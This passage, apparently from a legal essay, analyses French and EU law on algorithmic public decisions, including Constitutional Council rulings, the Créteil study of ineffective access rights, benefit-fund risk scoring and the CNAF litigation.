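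The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* gave the union part of what it wanted and established an important principle, a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. The Council derived this right from Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold public officials to account. It had recognised a similar right of access to public archives in 2017. Parliament may limit access to administrative documents for reasons of public interest, but not disproportionately.

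The Council accepted the secrecy of deliberations as such a reason. Universities announced the expected skills and general criteria before students applied, and rejected applicants could ask how their university had ranked and weighted the criteria. But third parties could learn nothing about the criteria that committees had actually used, even after admissions were over, and the Council found this disproportionate. It upheld the exemption only on condition that each institution publish those criteria once the national procedure has ended and state how far it used algorithms. Each institution can do this in a report, which must respect applicants' privacy.

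UNEF did not obtain the source code. The condition also helps the next year's applicants more than the current ones, who must choose before the report appears. In January 2019, the Défenseur des droits had recommended that applicants know the weighting in advance, arguing that this would not reveal the committees' judgment of any individual.

The Council also gave weight to the fact that Parcoursup was not fully automated, since a committee and then the head of the institution had to assess each application. Its commentary contrasts this with the decisions at issue in 2018. The Council thus accepted less transparency partly because humans were involved, which makes sense only if they do much of the assessment themselves. In February 2020 the Cour des comptes, France's public audit body, had reported that the committees worked in an increasingly automated way and recommended repealing the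 exemption.

### Tax data, cameras and intelligence

The Constitutional Council's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC, Dossier documentaire* (2023), a file of precedents for its case on Olympic security, groups four earlier rulings on algorithms. They include the 2018 decision, the ruling on Parcoursup and a tax decision of 27 December 2019.

The tax case concerned an experiment that let the tax and customs authorities collect what people publish on online platforms and search it for signs of fraud. The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2019) objected that this amounted to constant surveillance of public speech, and that the authorities could keep using posts that people had made by mistake and then deleted. The Council upheld most of the scheme, partly because the authorities could not open proceedings on the program's results alone and first had to assess the person's situation individually.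 Its file on the case lists the 2018 ruling among the precedents.

The 2023 case bears more directly on machine learning. Parliament had authorised software to analyse images from cameras and drones at large events until 31 March 2025. The government argued, as quoted in the Council's commentary, that nobody could watch all the cameras live and that the Paris police video network had drawn on more than 41,000 of them in 2020. The software was to alert staff to listed events that might indicate terrorism or serious danger to people. It could not use facial recognition.

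In *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Constitutional Council upheld the camera software experiment. It noted that the law covered systems based on learning and required that people be able to check the systems' criteria and data and correct any bias. It concluded that the systems and any changes to them remained under human "contrôle" and "maîtrise". The 1978 Act uses the second word for its control requirement. The Council therefore has no objection to machine learning as such. But the camera software could only raise an alert, and the law barred it from being the sole basis of any decision about an individual, so the ruling leaves open whether a machine-learning program may decide a benefit claim alone.

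Parliament tried to extend the experiment through a law on transport security. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), the Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even indirect, with the original bill. Because this ground was procedural, the Council did not have to reconsider the software itself.

Another decision, of 12 June 2025, affected the intelligence services' "algorithm", an automated search of communications data for signs of threats. Parliament had introduced the technique as an experiment in 2015 and made it permanent in 2021. According to a 2026 Senate opinion on a bill to change the legal framework, the Council's decision made the change necessary.

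## Whether the safeguards work in practice

The Constitutional Council upheld automated decisions because of the safeguards around them, but these safeguards help people only if administrations apply them and courts enforce them. The main evidence on this comes from Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) at the University of Paris-Est Créteil. For *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*, they filed their own requests for information about algorithms, then studied how the administrative courts handle disputes over it. They concluded that the right to this information is largely ineffective.

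### What the Créteil researchers tested

In 2023 the researchers picked 14 algorithms run by public bodies and companies, ranging from a metro turnstile to a model that estimates the risk of tax fraud. They invoked up to three rights for each: the GDPR right to learn the logic of an automated decision, the right to an algorithm's rules under article L. 311-3-1 of the Administrative Code, and the right to obtain source code as an administrative document. They received six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. The other came from Pôle emploi, the employment agency now called France Travail, which released the code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails.

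The fourteen algorithms were chosen for variety and are too few to give a rate of compliance, and some belonged to companies. The one successful request produced source code, which does not explain a decision about a particular person. Still, the requesters were specialists who knew which articles to cite, and an ordinary claimant would probably do no better.

The researchers then collected 163 judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone had relied on article L. 311-3-1. That is about six a month, very few for a country whose administrations calculate taxes and benefits by computer. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly orders to repay money that a fund said it had overpaid. The same lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in about 90% of the cases. He had worked on technology cases before specialising in benefits, and told the researchers that he had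 brought the article into benefit disputes because of a personal interest in digital law.

Only one judgment accepted that a missing notice made the decision unlawful. The researchers' table gives no ground for a partial annulment by the Lyon administrative court on 21 November 2023. But the court rejected the argument about the notice in its reasons, which the researchers reproduce in an annex, so the annulment must have had another basis. In about 40% of the judgments in the table, claimants won at least part of their case against the benefit funds on other grounds.

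These judgments concern the duty to notify people when an algorithm is used in a decision, and most of the disputes involved a human inspector, so they are poor evidence of how courts would apply article 47 to a decision made by computer alone. The courts' public database is also incomplete, and its search engine sometimes misses judgments. One lawyer made much the same argument in nearly every case, so the defeats amount to far fewer than 160 independent tests of the law.

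### Whether a risk score is part of the decision

Most of the claimants suspected that a program had selected them for inspection. The family benefit funds (caisses d'allocations familiales) use an algorithm to score claimants by risk and inspect those with high scores first. An inspector then examines the file, and the fund may order the person to repay. The courts almost always treated the scoring and the repayment order as separate steps. The score might explain why the fund had inspected someone, but the order was based on what the inspector had found.

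The reasoning is strongest in a Paris judgment of 3 January 2024. The claimant alleged that the local fund used IP addresses to detect people living abroad. The court answered that, even if it did, the decision rested mainly on an inspector's enquiries with the Paris education authority, the French consulate in Moscow and the claimant herself. That evidence would have been just as good if the investigation had started with a random check.

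The Council of State made the same distinction on 24 July 2023. The agency that oversees continuing training for health professionals used an algorithm to choose which training programmes to evaluate in a given year. The Council held that the notice duty applies when an individual decision is based "en tout ou partie" (in whole or in part) on an algorithm. But it found that no individual decision was based on this algorithm, including any measure the agency might take after a bad evaluation.

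Ducros and colleagues object that the judges are treating a single process as two, since the score led to the inspection and the inspection led to the repayment order. But an anonymous tip can also trigger an inspection without becoming the legal basis of what follows. Their other criticisms are harder to answer: the score places people under suspicion because of a probability rather than an established fact, it tends to reproduce social biases, and many of the "frauds" it uncovers are honest mistakes.

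Suppose that Claire, the tenant from the earlier example, and her neighbour both forget to declare the same amount of income, and the program selects only Claire for inspection because she is raising a child alone. The inspector correctly finds that she owes money, but her neighbour owes just as much and is not inspected. If the selection was discriminatory, an accurate inspection does not change that, and Claire could not discover it from her repayment order.

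The EU Court of Justice's credit-scoring ruling of 7 December 2023, *SCHUFA Holding*, treated the score itself as an automated decision, which might allow someone affected by a score to invoke the safeguards. The Défenseur des droits has suggested applying this reasoning in France.

Ducros and colleagues doubt that the Court's ruling on credit scores would help claimants challenge a repayment order. The Court treated the score as a decision in its own right, separate from the bank's refusal. By analogy, a benefit fund's score might be a decision, but the repayment order would still be a separate one. Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants challenge the selection itself.

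A claimant who did so would have to show that selection for inspection has a significant effect. This would be harder than in the credit case, because a poor credit score usually led to a refusal, while an inspection may find nothing wrong. But inspections can involve home visits and interviews, and people who depend on a benefit may reasonably fear losing it. If a French court accepted the argument, the fund would have to meet the conditions of article 47 and could no longer keep the workings of the score secret.

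### The challenge to the family benefit fund

On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, brought a case before the Council of State against the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the national family benefit fund, over its scoring of claimants. They asked the court to annul an implicit refusal by the fund's director. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), the algorithm gives claimants a monthly risk score between 0 and 1, and the system covers 32.3 million people.

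The organisations argue that processing so much personal data is disproportionate to its purpose and that the algorithm discriminates. In their reply to the fund, La Quadrature du Net and the others contend that targeting single-parent families, most of which are headed by women, is direct discrimination on grounds of sex. These arguments don't require them to prove that a particular repayment order was based on the score, so the distinction on which Desfarges's clients lost is much less of an obstacle here.

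The fund could argue that single parents may get higher scores because some benefits depend on living alone, which makes mistakes about a claimant's household likely and expensive. But it would have to justify the extra inspections by more than the model's accuracy, because a correlation that helps find errors can still be discriminatory. The coalition says an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects, and it submitted the study to the court that December.

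The fund began using a new algorithm in January 2026, while the case was under way. It had earlier refused to disclose its source code, but on 15 January it published the new model's code on its website. Five days later, it was still defending the secrecy of the code in its written arguments, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court. The challenged refusal dated from when the fund used the previous model, built in 2018, so on 28 January the association asked for that model's code as well. The fund had not replied when La Quadrature du Net (2026) filed further observations in February.

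Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, bringing the total to 25, according to EDRi's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The Défenseur des droits also made submissions. The Council of State planned to close the written phase at the end of January, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected a hearing in the spring. The coalition wanted the case referred to the EU Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across the Union.

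### Whether a missing notice voids a decision

The one successful argument about a missing notice came before the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise on 6 December 2022. A woman contesting an order to repay housing benefit said that the fund had used an algorithmic formula, and the fund did not deny it. The court noted that an inspector's investigation does not rule out also using such a formula to determine what a claimant is entitled to or owes. It held that the missing notice was a formal flaw that made the order unlawful.

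This reasoning concerns how the debt was calculated. Most of the other judgments ignore that step and focus on how the fund chose whom to inspect. An inspector may establish that Claire lives with a partner, but software will probably calculate how much she has to repay. The official guide on data.gouv.fr counts even a spreadsheet as an algorithm. Under that definition, a great many repayment orders need a notice, regardless of how the fund selected the claimant.

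The same court rejected the argument in two other cases the next day. In one, it held that the repayment orders followed an inspector's investigation and so did not rest on an algorithm. In the other, the judge had to decide the claimant's entitlement afresh, so any flaws in the fund's decision were irrelevant. The woman who won may have succeeded largely because the fund did not contest what she said.

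In 37 judgments the courts added that the Administrative Code provides "only" for communication to people who ask, a remark that seems to deprive the notice of any legal force. Ducros and colleagues think it treats the notice as a formality whose absence cannot affect the decision. The remark misstates article L. 311-3-1, which requires the decision itself to contain the notice and makes only the algorithm's rules available on request. The claimants may have added to the confusion by also relying on article R. 311-3-1-2, which does deal with information given on request. The courts usually made the remark after finding that no algorithm lay behind the decision, so it was not essential to the result and is not a settled rule, even though it was often repeated.

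It is debatable whether omitting the notice that an algorithm was used should invalidate a decision. French administrative courts annul a decision for a breach of form only if the requirement is a substantial one, such as the duty to give reasons. Ducros and colleagues argue that the notice can meet this test, since people who do not know about an algorithm cannot ask for its rules and so cannot learn the full reasons for the decision. They concede that an administration must give reasons without being asked but discloses an algorithm's rules only on request.

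The researchers' argument is harder to make because Parliament, in 2018, expressly made decisions void for lack of a notice only when they are solely automated. The researchers reply that the Senate had wanted to confirm a consequence that already followed from the 2016 law, and that moving the penalty into the 1978 Act created the confusion. Their account of the history is plausible, but it does not oblige a court to find the notice substantial in other cases, though the 2018 Act does not prevent a court from doing so.

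The critics have a stronger case about proof. Five judgments faulted claimants for failing to show that the fund had used an algorithm, although the notice should have told them this. Under the Council of State's own case law, a court cannot demand evidence from one party if only the other can have it. Some judgments from Toulouse add that the claimants had never asked for the algorithm's rules. That criticism is fairer, since by then they had a lawyer who suspected that the fund used an algorithm.

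Few of these points reach a higher court. Claimants cannot appeal against judgments on the funds' decisions. They can only ask the Council of State to review a judgment on points of law, and they almost never do. Ducros and colleagues attribute this to discouragement and the difficulty of getting legal aid for such a case.

### Whether officials really decide

Most of the conditions in article 47 no longer apply if an official takes part in a decision, so it matters what that official does. The 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome, and a person who merely approves whatever appears on the screen does not qualify.

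The Défenseur des droits questions how meaningful human intervention is in decisions that administrations describe as only partly automated. It receives few complaints about algorithms, which it explains by noting that people contest the result and cannot see the process behind it. The small number is therefore weak evidence that the process works. Some of the complaints point to problems that may be systemic, especially with Affelnet, the software that assigns pupils to lycées.

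In many of the benefit cases, people did real work. A judgment from Cergy-Pontoise, for example, describes an inspector who visited a man at home in October 2019 and interviewed him again in December before concluding that he did not live permanently in France. Other judgments contain much less evidence of this. In November 2023 the Strasbourg court found that no algorithm was involved because the overpayments had been established from the claimant's own declarations. But a program would use the same declarations to calculate a benefit, so they do not show that an official assessed anything.

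The courts also disagree about how much human involvement removes the duty to give notice. Eight judgments rejected the claimant's argument because the decision did not rest *solely* on an algorithm. Five, including the Council of State's ruling of July 2023, applied the duty to decisions based wholly or partly on an algorithm. The second reading is clearly right, because the word "solely" appears in article 47, not in article L. 311-3-1. If it did appear in L. 311-3-1, a token reviewer would be enough to make the notice unnecessary.

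Even the guarantee of a human answer on appeal can work against claimants. Someone who disputes a decision about the *revenu de solidarité active*, France's minimum income benefit, must first appeal to the president of the département. The president's answer replaces the original decision, so the Montpellier court refused to consider whether the original should have contained a notice. In the Melun case, the département never answered, which the law treats as a refusal, and the court held that such a refusal could not result from an algorithm. That is correct, but it means a claimant can lose the argument about the notice without anyone having reconsidered the case.

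### What explanation people can get

The EU Court of Justice set a demanding standard for explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

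Claire's office could easily meet this standard by telling her that she would have kept her full €240 if her reported income had been €1,200 instead of €1,350. Such an explanation is harder to produce for a risk score that combines dozens of variables, but it is still possible, and most people would find it more useful than the source code. The code is more useful to associations and researchers, who can test it for bias across many cases.

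The ruling also limits secrecy by requiring a company that invokes trade secrets to submit the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. The position is different for a public body that withholds fraud criteria to protect its investigations, because national law can restrict people's rights for such purposes under the GDPR. Article L. 311-3-1 of the French code also covers decisions in which an official takes part, whereas the ruling concerned an automated decision under article 22 of the GDPR.

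Neither right is easy to use. Between June 2022 and August 2024 the Créteil researchers found only two relevant judgments on access to source code. They had also hoped to study the opinions of the commission d'accès aux documents administratifs, which people must consult before going to court over access to documents, but the commission could not supply a complete set because it had no satisfactory way of anonymising them. One of the researchers formally asked the commission to rule on its own refusal. In January 2024 it gave itself a year to release the older opinions, but it missed that deadline.

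The CNIL could do some of the enforcement that individual claimants cannot. Ducros and colleagues find that it has done little with the right to know an algorithm's logic. They also hold it largely responsible for the fact that the right to contest automated reasoning, part of the original 1978 Act, was nearly abandoned around 1990. The criticism fairly describes the CNIL's priorities, since automated decisions were not among its main grounds for sanctions in 2025. But the CNIL did act against the ministry over Admission post-bac in 2017, and its cooperation with the Dutch authority led to the fine against Uber.

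The Uber case also shows how long enforcement can take. The drivers complained in 2020 and, after a first fine of €10 million, the larger fine over automated decisions came only in August 2026, according to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*. A benefit claimant with a repayment order cannot wait six years, and the CNIL cannot fine the State. Some associations have therefore turned to helping people act for themselves. Changer de Cap, the Fondation pour le Logement and Amnesty International France's foundation support Espace de droits, a website launched to help people request explanations from benefit funds and other public bodies and challenge their decisions.
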